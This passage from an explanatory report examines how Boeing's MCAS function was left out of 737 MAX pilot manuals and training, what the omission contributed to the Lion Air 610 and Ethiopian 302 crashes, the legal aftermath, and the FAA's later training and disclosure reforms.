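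The motive is therefore documented, at least for this group. The House Committee noted that no senior officials took part. Boeing replied that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about it by name and described it as new. The evidence for this includes a 75-page presentation on MAX training that Boeing gave Southwest in July 2014, with two slides about MCAS.

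But Boeing's description of MCAS probably affected how closely the FAA examined it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA had therefore not made it an area of emphasis. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers on features of the MAX that needed special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

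In 2012 Boeing considered adding a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed to activate, but dropped the idea because the existing light for the speed trim system would cover that failure. Every MAX pilot would have learned from a separate light that MCAS existed.

### The request to remove it from the manual

In June 2015 Boeing briefed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office responsible for the FSB's report and the training decision. Boeing said that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time.

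The redesign and the request to remove MCAS from the manual came on the same day. The House Committee puts the approval of the redesign at 8:00 on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material, on the grounds that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal conditions. The FAA official agreed. (Two footnotes in the committee's report date the email to 3 March, but the detailed timeline and most other references give the 30th.)

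The evidence does not show that anyone planned the timing, although it looks suspicious. The FAA official did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner did. Leverkuhn said he had not known about Forkner's request, and Teal could not recall whether he had known about it. Both managers believed that someone should have told Forkner's team about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had.

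Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told the committee that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. The committee thought this explanation did not fit the 2013 email, which was about avoiding costs, but wrote that it was hard to know whether Boeing had been deliberately deceptive or had shown poor judgement.

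### Level B, on an old description

The FSB evaluated the MAX in July and August 2016. On 16 August the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally decided on Level B. According to the Department of Justice, it did so partly because it understood that MCAS worked only in high-speed wind-up turns.

By then, Boeing had disclosed the redesign to the FAA, but only to the staff who decided whether the aircraft was airworthy. The Aircraft Evaluation Group evaluated training and had different managers. At Boeing, too, Forkner's team dealt with the training evaluators, while a separate group dealt with airworthiness. Nobody at Boeing or the FAA passed the information from the airworthiness side to the training side.

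The evaluators were unlikely to discover the change themselves. With working sensors, MCAS activated only when the aircraft was close to a stall, so a pilot could fly a normal check without encountering it. To see the problem, the evaluators would have needed to simulate a failed sensor, and they had no particular reason to do so for a function they believed operated only in an extreme manoeuvre.

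On the day of the decision, the chief technical pilot reminded colleagues that the approval was provisional and assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane", although Boeing had approved a significant change four and a half months earlier.

### From an outdated description to a missing one

On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He told a colleague in an internal chat that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. The exchange is good evidence that neither man knew about the wider speed range when the FAA made its provisional decision.

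By Boeing's own admission, this is also when a mistake became a fraud. Boeing has accepted that the two men then understood that the training evaluators had the wrong impression, and that they conspired to deceive the evaluators from November 2016 until December 2018. Five days before the simulator session, the chief technical pilot wrote that telling the regulators about a difference "would be a huge threat" to the Level B decision. He was discussing a possible change to another part of the flight controls, but the remark shows how he thought about disclosure at the time.

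On 17 January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the tables of differences between the two generations. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March, and in July the FSB's report confirmed Level B training without mentioning MCAS.

Besides setting the training level, an FSB report identifies information about an aircraft's systems that the manufacturer must include in manuals and training material for American airlines. Because the 737 MAX report left out MCAS, an airline that followed it exactly would still teach its pilots nothing about the function.

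### Did pilots need to know about MCAS?

Boeing's main defence was that pilots already had the procedure they needed. All 737 pilots learn to handle a runaway stabilizer, in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer towards one end of its travel. They cut off the motor with switches on the centre console, which also stops MCAS, and then trim by hand. Boeing told the House Committee that its experts and pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor, and had decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques and procedures.

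The defence has some merit, because a checklist is most useful when it works without a diagnosis, and a manual that described every function would be very hard to use. But pilots had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer before they could apply the procedure. Unlike a typical runaway, MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switch and started again five seconds after the pilot released it. 737 pilots are also used to the speed trim system moving the stabilizer by itself, and the Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who didn't know about MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. A short description in the manual would at least have given pilots another explanation to consider.

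Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to recognize an erroneous MCAS activation. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its pilots reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported this asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react fast enough to justify a lower hazard rating.

Boeing's later design documents gave the lower rating, provided that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. Boeing could argue that the standard runaway training met this condition. But it removed information that would have helped pilots recognise the runaway, while still relying on them to do so for safety. Boeing updated these documents until 2018 and could find no record of showing any of them to the FAA.

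The FSB did not test the defence because it did not know that there was anything to test. It could have put 737 pilots in a simulator, failed a sensor without warning and watched what they did. If they had all reached for the right switches, Boeing would have had a good case for leaving MCAS out of pilot training.

In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing still told the FAA that the differences relating to MCAS "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". This is essentially the FSB's condition for assigning no level to a difference. Boeing had made that judgement in place of the FSB, which did not have the facts to check it. By October 2019 Boeing had changed its position, and one of its chief engineers testified that it would add information about MCAS to the manuals.

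Boeing might have kept its Level B approval even if it had fully disclosed the MCAS redesign in 2016. The FSB now grades the addition of MCAS itself at Level B, although it requires simulator exercises for the move to the MAX as a whole. The computer course that Boeing wanted could have included a lesson on MCAS and a few questions about it. But nobody at Boeing could be sure in 2016 that Level B would be enough, and an honest account of the redesign might have led the FSB to ask for more training.

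### What happened in court

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The department agreed to defer the prosecution, and Boeing paid a $243.6 million penalty and set up a $500 million fund for the victims' families.

Prosecutors also charged Forkner, but a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022. The verdict does not legally contradict Boeing's admissions, because a company can accept responsibility for what its employees did without proving anything against them personally. But Boeing's account of what Forkner, its chief technical pilot, knew and intended comes from a settlement to which he was not a party.

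In May 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the single charge against it, but the judge rejected the plea agreement that December.

In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company agreed to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million and $444.5 million in compensation for the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said he had no authority to reject the deal, even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

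Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court found that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to consultation and fair treatment when they reached the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

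Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that, as of 1 September 2026, payments from the new fund were about to begin. An equal split comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 victims. The agreement lasts two years, but the department can extend it by up to a year or end it early. No court has tried Boeing on the facts, and the department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the agreement.

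### How the method failed

In August 2016 the FSB graded the MAX using a description of the earlier version of MCAS, so the training level it chose did not reflect the redesign. By July 2017 the report no longer mentioned MCAS. Even if the five levels, the tests and the table of minimum requirements had all worked as the FAA intended, pilots would still have learned nothing about MCAS.

Keeping MCAS in the manual would have solved only part of the problem. In slides it showed Southwest in 2014, Boeing said that MCAS was not active in normal operation and moved the trim wheel only a small amount. If Boeing had copied that description into the manual and never revised it, pilots would have known that MCAS existed but badly underestimated what it could do. The international review found that some certification documents were outdated in the same way, because Boeing had not revised them to describe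 the low-speed function.

When the chief technical pilot's colleague heard about the change, his first response in the chat was that they would have to revise the description of speed trim. But the two men had found out by accident, seven and a half months after the redesign. The Level B approval was based on the assumption that the aircraft's systems would not change significantly, yet nobody made sure that the people who approved a change told the people who had relied on that assumption.

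It might have helped if the FSB had recorded which version of MCAS its approval covered, and the approval had lapsed when Boeing changed that version. Boeing would then have had to return to the FSB with the new software before airlines could use the Level B course.

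## How much did the missing training contribute to the two crashes?

A false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS on three airline flights. The pilots on the first flight did not know about MCAS, yet regained control and landed safely. The last flight crashed four months after Boeing and the FAA published instructions for dealing with the fault. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the crashes, but there is good evidence that it contributed, especially on Lion Air 610.

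The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Investigators measure the stabilizer's position in units, from 0 (full nose-down) to 17 (full nose-up). *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau [EAIB], 2022) puts neutral at 4 units.

### The crew that landed safely

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after takeoff and ran for about 96 minutes, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

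The captain kept the nose at 15 degrees and the engines at takeoff thrust. He compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against a standby instrument, which confirmed that his was faulty. The crew also completed the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots must know from memory. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

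The first officer trimmed the nose up, but a few seconds later the stabilizer moved nose-down again. After this happened three times, he said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a runaway stabilizer and cut off the electric trim motor at 14:28:08, more than two minutes after he had radioed an urgency call. When he later turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

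This supports Boeing's argument that pilots could handle a faulty MCAS with a procedure they already knew. But the crew needed several activations to recognise the problem, and they had an extra pilot watching.

The omission may have done more harm after they landed. In his safety report, the captain wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". This was a reasonable guess for a pilot who didn't know about MCAS, but it misidentified the fault to the airline. He also knew about the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches but left both out of the maintenance log. Because neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew had this information, the Indonesian investigators listed these gaps as a contributing factor, in wording reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

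The captain had continued to Jakarta because none of his checklists told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. By contrast, 24 of the 30 flights with stick shaker activations in Boeing's records between 2001 and 2018 turned back or diverted. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 8:30 the next morning, local time, about two hours after the same aircraft had crashed.

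### Lion Air 610

The left stick shaker started at 23:20:35 as the nosewheel left the runway. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed memory items about a minute later, but the first officer did not respond. At 23:22:33 the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, finished retracting. MCAS then moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds.

The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so extending them disabled it, and they stayed at least partly extended for more than two and a half minutes. The crew then retracted them, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS started again as soon as they were fully up.

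I think this is the best evidence that the missing information mattered. The crew had accidentally found a way to stop MCAS but could not have known it. A sentence in the manual could have given them a reason to leave the flaps out and return to Jakarta. They might still have missed the connection, since they were dealing with several warnings and looking for a different checklist.

Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The first officer was also reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic controllers, who kept assigning new headings. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline does not show the captain explaining how much trim he had been using.

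The captain had usually trimmed for between three and nine seconds at a time. The first officer's inputs were mostly much shorter:

| Start of MCAS activation | Duration | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest stabilizer position reported | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
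| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller about altitude, replied that it was OK. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

### What pilots learned in November 2018

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which required airlines to add a warning and instructions to their flight manuals.

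The bulletin warned pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading might cause repeated nose-down trim. They could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control column, but it might start again five seconds after they let go. The bulletin listed the other warnings that could appear with it, and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. It also mentioned they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting off the trim motor.

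Neither document named MCAS or explained that it worked only with the flaps retracted. Boeing gave airlines both facts in a separate message on 10 November.

Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had complied with the directive by revising its flight manual on 8 November. This shows that the instructions were in the manual, but not how well any pilot understood them. The captain of Ethiopian 302 had flown 8,122 hours, including 103 on the MAX. He had taken his MAX differences course on a computer in July 2018, and his last two proficiency checks in a MAX simulator were also before the bulletin. The first officer had flown 361 hours in total and had qualified on the 737 in December.

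### Ethiopian 302

The flight took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. EAIB's account of the trim movements is as follows:

| Time | What happened | Stabilizer position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left angle-of-attack reading jumped and the left stick shaker started | About 5.6 units |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engaged on the third attempt and disconnected about half a minute later | 4.6 units |
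| 05:40:00 | MCAS activated for 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activated for about 7 seconds, and the captain trimmed nose-up for 9 | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut off the electric trim motor | 2.3 units |
| 05:41:46 | The first officer tried to trim by hand and soon said that it was not working | 2.3 units by 05:43:11 |
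| 05:43:11 | The motor was back on, and a pilot made two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activated for about 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stopped | – |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they cut off the motor 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. The bulletin may have helped them think of the switches, although ordinary runaway stabilizer training could have done the same. MCAS sent another nose-down command five seconds after the cutoff, but the switches kept the stabilizer from moving.

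But the stabilizer was now stuck more than two units below where it had been before MCAS activated. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 lb (43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. For comparison, the certification rules that KNKT reproduces limit the force on the pitch controls in normal handling tests to 75 lb for short periods with both hands and 10 lb for long periods.

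### Why the switches were not enough

The crew needed to trim the nose most of the way back up before they cut off the motor. In its second activation, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 1.9 units, at 0.27 units per second for seven seconds. The captain then trimmed for nine seconds, which only reversed that movement. At the captain's rate, he would have needed about 11 more seconds to return to 4.6 units, and would then have had to cut off the motor within five seconds, before MCAS activated again.

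The captain stopped trimming just after the ground proximity warnings disappeared. The immediate danger probably seemed over, and he had no display showing how much more trim he needed. The bulletin said pilots *could* relieve the force on the column first, but a pilot could easily read this as optional.

With the motor off, pilots move the stabilizer by turning a wheel that cables connect to a screw in the tail. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up, because the air pushes harder on the tail. Pulling on the column raises the elevator, which adds to the load. Pilots can reduce the load by pulling less while they turn the wheel, but this lets the nose drop. When the first officer tried the wheel, the aircraft was only about 3,100 feet above the airfield and both pilots were struggling to keep the nose up.

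They were also flying very fast. The aircraft was travelling at 332 knots when they cut off the motor, and it passed its 340-knot limit 43 seconds later. The engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight, partly because the false sensor reading stopped the flight computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots got no explicit alert about this, and the captain's display showed too low a speed. But the overspeed warning was sounding and both pilots mentioned the speed, so they had reason to reduce thrust.

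Turning the trim motor back on could have saved the aircraft if the pilots had held the trim switch long enough. But they made only two very short inputs, which restarted MCAS's five-second delay, and MCAS then pushed the nose down one final time.

Pilots could learn from a bulletin which switches to use, but reading it could not give them practice in judging how long to trim, controlling their speed, and deciding who should pull the column and who should turn the trim wheel, all while the column was shaking. The FAA classes such practice as Level D training and a notice as only Level A.

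### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists four assumptions that Boeing had used:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
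- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately act to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, for instance, the FAA treated heavy control forces after a failure as short-lived because it assumed the pilot would act immediately to reduce them.

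The assumptions affected the design through Boeing's hazard rating. Boeing's pilots tested the hazard in an engineering simulator, where the stabilizer moved at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. According to KNKT, they let it reach its limit and beyond before they recovered, and they could recover with the elevator alone. Boeing rated the hazard "major", meaning that it should be rare and might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. A more severe rating would have brought stricter design requirements.

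When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it kept the same hazard rating. Boeing's pilots judged that an unwanted activation at low speed was a "minor" hazard. The high-speed case was worse, but the redesign had not increased MCAS's power at high speed, so Boeing concluded that its earlier tests were still valid.

In Boeing's simulator tests, pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop, but Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause these effects. On the real flights, the same failure also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. The Ethiopian crew also had a master caution light. Boeing had tested whether pilots could recover from an unwanted stabilizer movement, but not whether they would recognise one among so many other problems.

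The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. If 99% of crews would have responded as Boeing expected, the chance of three independent crews all failing to do so would be one in a million. Two of the crews worked for the same airline, so they weren't entirely independent, but Boeing's assumptions still look much too optimistic.

AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced, and stressed that the NTSB had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for every alert and indication a failure could produce.

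### How other pilots performed in simulators

The evidence from simulators is limited, but it also suggests that Boeing expected too much of pilots. In 2012 one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator. In December 2019 pilots from several airlines flew simulated emergencies as part of the work to return the MAX to service, and they often relied on their general flying skills instead of following the correct procedures. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

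By then the whole industry knew about MCAS, so lack of information was unlikely to have caused the mistakes. But we can't infer from these tests how often crews would have crashed in the original aircraft. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, and these pilots had a different task from a crew facing an unexpected failure shortly after takeoff.

### The dispute over the causes

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, including Boeing's assumptions, the reliance on one sensor and a badly calibrated replacement part. Another was the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for pilots to respond. The investigators also criticised the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication, and noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reported an investigator's view that the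 accident would not have happened without all nine factors together.

The Ethiopian investigators gave a much narrower account. They named the repeated MCAS commands, caused by a false sensor reading, as the probable cause and described the activation as unrecoverable, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. American and French investigators who had taken part in the investigation objected to the result and published separate comments, which Flightradar24 called a "highly unusual step".

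The NTSB (2022) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. It wanted the Ethiopian report to also list the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust as causes. France's BEA, which had extracted the data from the flight recorders, also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

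The BEA was especially concerned about the period before MCAS first activated. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA argued the stick shaker should have prompted the crew to start the stall recovery procedure from memory, which includes disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle. They should also have run the unreliable airspeed checklist, which sets a fixed pitch and thrust. Instead, they left the automatic throttle engaged and the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot. AIN (2023) reported that the BEA wanted to add five crew-related contributing factors.

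The first Lion Air flight gives some support to the BEA's view. Its captain didn't follow the stall recovery procedure either, since he kept the nose high and the engines at takeoff thrust. But he checked which instruments were wrong, and his crew completed the memory items for unreliable airspeed. Neither of the crews that crashed did these things early in the flight. Doing them may have left the surviving crew with more attention to spare when the stabilizer started moving.

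The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A well-prepared crew might have saved Ethiopian 302, even if Boeing was wrong to assume that crews would reliably do so. An aircraft's safety depends on what ordinary crews are likely to do, including tired or inexperienced ones.

The investigators also disagreed about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck it. The EAIB pointed to electrical and flight control faults that began 18 days after Boeing delivered the aircraft, and said that a bird could not explain them. A fault in a power outlet or the auxiliary engine is weak evidence of what broke the sensor. The cause of the failure would not change what the pilots needed to know, because any failure that produced a high enough reading could activate MCAS.

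None of these agencies was a complete outsider. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing built and certified the aircraft. This is a reason to rely more on the flight data than on any agency's summary of the cause.

### How much better training could have achieved

The design appears to have mattered most. The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. If MCAS had compared their readings, as the redesigned version does, it would not have activated on any of the three flights, whatever the pilots knew. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash, but not the Ethiopian one.

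Better information might have saved Lion Air 610. With it, the previous crew could have reported the right fault, and the accident crew could have left the flaps out or recognised sooner that they needed the cutout switches. None of this is certain, because the accident crew were already struggling with a checklist for a problem they did know about.

Practice would probably have helped the Ethiopian 302 crew more than further reading. They used the right switches, but before they had trimmed the nose up far enough, and then could not move the trim wheel by hand. A simulator session could have shown them why the order mattered.

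So the omission removed one defence against a dangerous design, and the bulletin only partly restored it. Even good training would have left passengers dependent on the crew responding quickly and correctly every time a sensor failed. According to the House Committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, even assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions and respond correctly within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which was not ready when Ethiopian 302 took off.

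## What did regulators change about disclosure and training afterwards?

After the crashes, the FAA first proposed requiring only ground training. Since November 2020 it has required every pilot to complete a special course, including simulator or flight training, before flying the MAX. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about functions like MCAS.

### The training verdict on each software version

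In March 2019, the month of the Ethiopian crash, the FSB evaluated two releases of the MAX's flight control computer software, P11.1 and P12.1. According to the FAA's November 2020 report, the board compared a 737-8 running the revised P11.1 software with the older 737-800 and found that its 2016 conclusions about handling still held. It then found P12.1 equivalent to P11.1.

A draft report followed in April. According to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* (2019), airlines would have to teach pilots how MCAS worked, how it could fail and which alerts would appear, but would not have to use a simulator. The FSB had found the modified MCAS "operationally suitable", although Boeing had not yet submitted the final software.

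These comparisons could miss inadequate training, because P12.1 may need no more training than P11.1 while pilots have too little for both. The starting point was the 2016 evaluation, for which the FSB had an outdated description of MCAS. A manufacturer could pass a long series of updates this way, each equivalent to the last, without anyone correcting the original mistake. The FAA's summary of the March tests also does not mention a failed sensor, the condition that had made MCAS dangerous.

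In September 2020 the FSB evaluated a later release, P12.1.2, together with revised emergency checklists and all of Boeing's proposed pilot training. By then airline pilots had struggled with simulated emergencies, and Boeing had recommended simulator training. The FAA took public comments on a new draft until 2 November, according to Airport Technology. It issued the final report on 16 November, two days before it lifted the grounding order.

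| Date | What the FSB evaluated | Result for training |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2016 | The 737-8 against the 737-800 | Level B |
| March 2019 | Release P11.1, for handling | The 2016 handling result still held |
| March 2019 | Release P12.1 against P11.1 | Equivalent; the April draft added ground training on MCAS |
| September 2020 | Release P12.1.2, new checklists and the proposed training | A special course with simulator or flight exercises |

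The 2020 report described the special course as training for a MAX with P12.1.2 installed, which is close to a version-specific qualification. The FAA's August 2026 draft describes the same course as training for the 737 MAX in general. Both documents tell airlines to teach the "latest" description of the flight control computers. This keeps lessons up to date, but a pilot who qualified on an older release might not learn about a change until their next recurrent training, unless the FAA set a separate requirement.

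Other regulators had to make their own decisions about the MAX. Transport Canada, for example, publishes its own evaluation report, which it later aligned more closely with the FAA's.

### Why Level E did not lead to a new type rating

The MDR table now lists "E*/B" for moving from the Next Generation to the MAX, which means that pilots must train in a high-grade simulator or the aircraft, but the only check is an exam. The asterisk refers to the special course, which the FAA sets out in an appendix to the FSB's report.

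The MAX kept the 737's type rating despite the Level E entry. The FSB had not found a large difference in handling, and the FAA appears to have wanted a realistic simulator because pilots needed to practise dealing with failures. Adding an asterisk allowed the FAA to require the simulator without dividing 737 pilots into two groups. After the course, pilots need only Level B training to stay current on both generations.

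The checking level is surprisingly low. Pilots must complete the exercises, but the FAA's minimum standard does not require an examiner to grade their flying. An instructor would presumably make a pilot repeat a poor attempt, and later proficiency checks may reveal a weakness. Still, the Ethiopian crew correctly identified the procedure but had difficulty carrying it out, and a written exam cannot test that ability very well.

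The entry for the move back to the Next Generation is "B/B". The FSB tested a course for this move in September 2017. The FAA doesn't explain the lower level, but a pilot coming from the MAX has already practised manual trim and runaway stabilizer procedures, and the FAA allows that practice in a simulator of either generation.

### What pilots do on the special course

In ground training, pilots study seven emergency checklists, including those for a runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed. They learn when MCAS operates, how the flight control computers could send wrong trim commands, and how the cockpit alerts them if MCAS fails. They also learn how to work out which airspeed reading to trust, and why the trim wheel gets harder to turn at some speeds.

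They then fly these exercises:

| Exercise | Who flies it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS activation | Each pilot | The aircraft approaches or enters a stall with the flaps up. MCAS trims the nose down, then trims it back up during the recovery |
| Runaway stabilizer | Each pilot | The pilot recognises the fault, follows the checklist and trims by hand, using each of Boeing's techniques |
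| Manual trim in normal manoeuvres | Each pilot | The pilot trims by hand while approaching to land, abandoning a landing and levelling off |
| Trim monitor | Either pilot | A monitor that compares the two flight control computers detects a problem. The crew must land to see how a revised warning light behaves |
| False high angle of attack on takeoff | Either pilot | The crew deals with the resulting alerts, then abandons a landing with the fault still present |

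The last exercise closely resembles the start of all three MCAS flights. But one pilot can watch while the other flies, so some pilots will complete the course without flying this exercise themselves.

The FAA also tells instructors to emphasise that pilots should try to relieve the column force with electric trim before they use the cutout switches. Boeing's November 2018 bulletin had made this step sound optional. Pilots must repeat the training on runaway stabilizer and on a falsely high angle of attack at least once every 36 months. Next Generation pilots must also take the angle of attack training, although their aircraft does not have MCAS.

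The 2026 draft contains a small cross-referencing error. For details of the runaway stabilizer exercise, the appendix sends readers to paragraph 9.2.2.5, which was correct in 2020, but the FAA has since inserted new paragraphs and 9.2.2.5 now covers vision systems. An instructor would probably notice, and the FAA can easily correct the reference before publishing the final report. Still, the FAA changed one part of the document without updating another part that relied on it, much as Boeing redesigned MCAS without telling the people who described it to the FSB.

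### What manufacturers must now disclose

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. The FAA explains what the Act means for pilot training in its 2025 circular on Flight Standardization Board evaluations. The circular is only guidance, but the Act itself requires disclosure of safety-critical information.

For large transport aircraft, the FAA asks the manufacturer for information about failures and malfunctions that could have hazardous or catastrophic results. This includes the design, purpose, failure modes and cockpit indications of any system that operates a safety-critical function or changes the aircraft's flight path or speed "without being commanded by the flightcrew". Autopilots and automatic throttles are examples. The FAA also includes software that a manufacturer adds to make the aircraft's handling comply with the rules, which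 describes MCAS almost exactly.

The wording covers what a system does, so a manufacturer can't avoid disclosure by giving a new function an old name. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. That description would not avoid disclosure now, because speed trim also moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilot.

A manufacturer must also give more information about what it expects of pilots. If it rates a new kind of failure as hazardous instead of catastrophic because it expects the crew to intervene, the FAA asks for any information pilots need in training to make that expectation realistic. For airliners with 30 or more seats, the FAA also asks why the manufacturer expects pilots to respond that way, and how quickly they must do so before the problem gets worse. An honest answer about MCAS in 2016 would have included Boeing's own evidence that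 pilots could be slow to respond.

However, the FAA requests this reasoning only for failures that the manufacturer rates "major" or worse. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation at low speed as minor, so extending MCAS to low speeds might not have triggered the request by itself. The FAA also exempts failures already proven or studied in past operations. Boeing could have argued that an MCAS failure was just another case of runaway stabilizer, which 737 pilots had trained for since long before the MAX. The FSB could have rejected this argument only if it knew that MCAS stopped and restarted in an unusual way.

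It is also unclear how far the duty to describe systems that act without a pilot's command depends on the manufacturer's own hazard ratings. The FAA lists these systems under information about failures that could be hazardous or catastrophic, so a manufacturer might conclude that the duty excludes a function with a lower rating. This would be a poor reading given why Congress passed the Act, and the phrase "could result" seems to refer to what might actually happen, whatever the function's rating. But the manufacturer is the first to judge the hazard, and Boeing misjudged the hazard from MCAS.

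The Act also led the FAA to add human factors to the FSB's process. This field studies how people's abilities and limitations affect their use of equipment. The FAA can ask a manufacturer to analyse how design changes, individually and in combination, affect pilots, and the FSB can consult specialists. This should help the FSB judge the combined effect of the many small differences between 737 generations.

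### More varied test pilots

Before the MAX was grounded, the airline pilots in FSB evaluations typically came from American carriers and did not necessarily represent a range of skill, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The FAA then aimed to develop training for the airlines it regulated, although regulators elsewhere also used the results. The Act now requires the evaluations to include pilots of varying experience from both American and foreign airlines, Flying reported. The FAA had already used this approach when it re-evaluated the MAX.

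Eight pilots evaluated the 737-10 in 2026. The United States, Canada and Ireland had each licensed one of the captains and one of the first officers, and the other two pilots were captains from the FAA. The three first officers had between 2,600 and 4,427 hours of experience.

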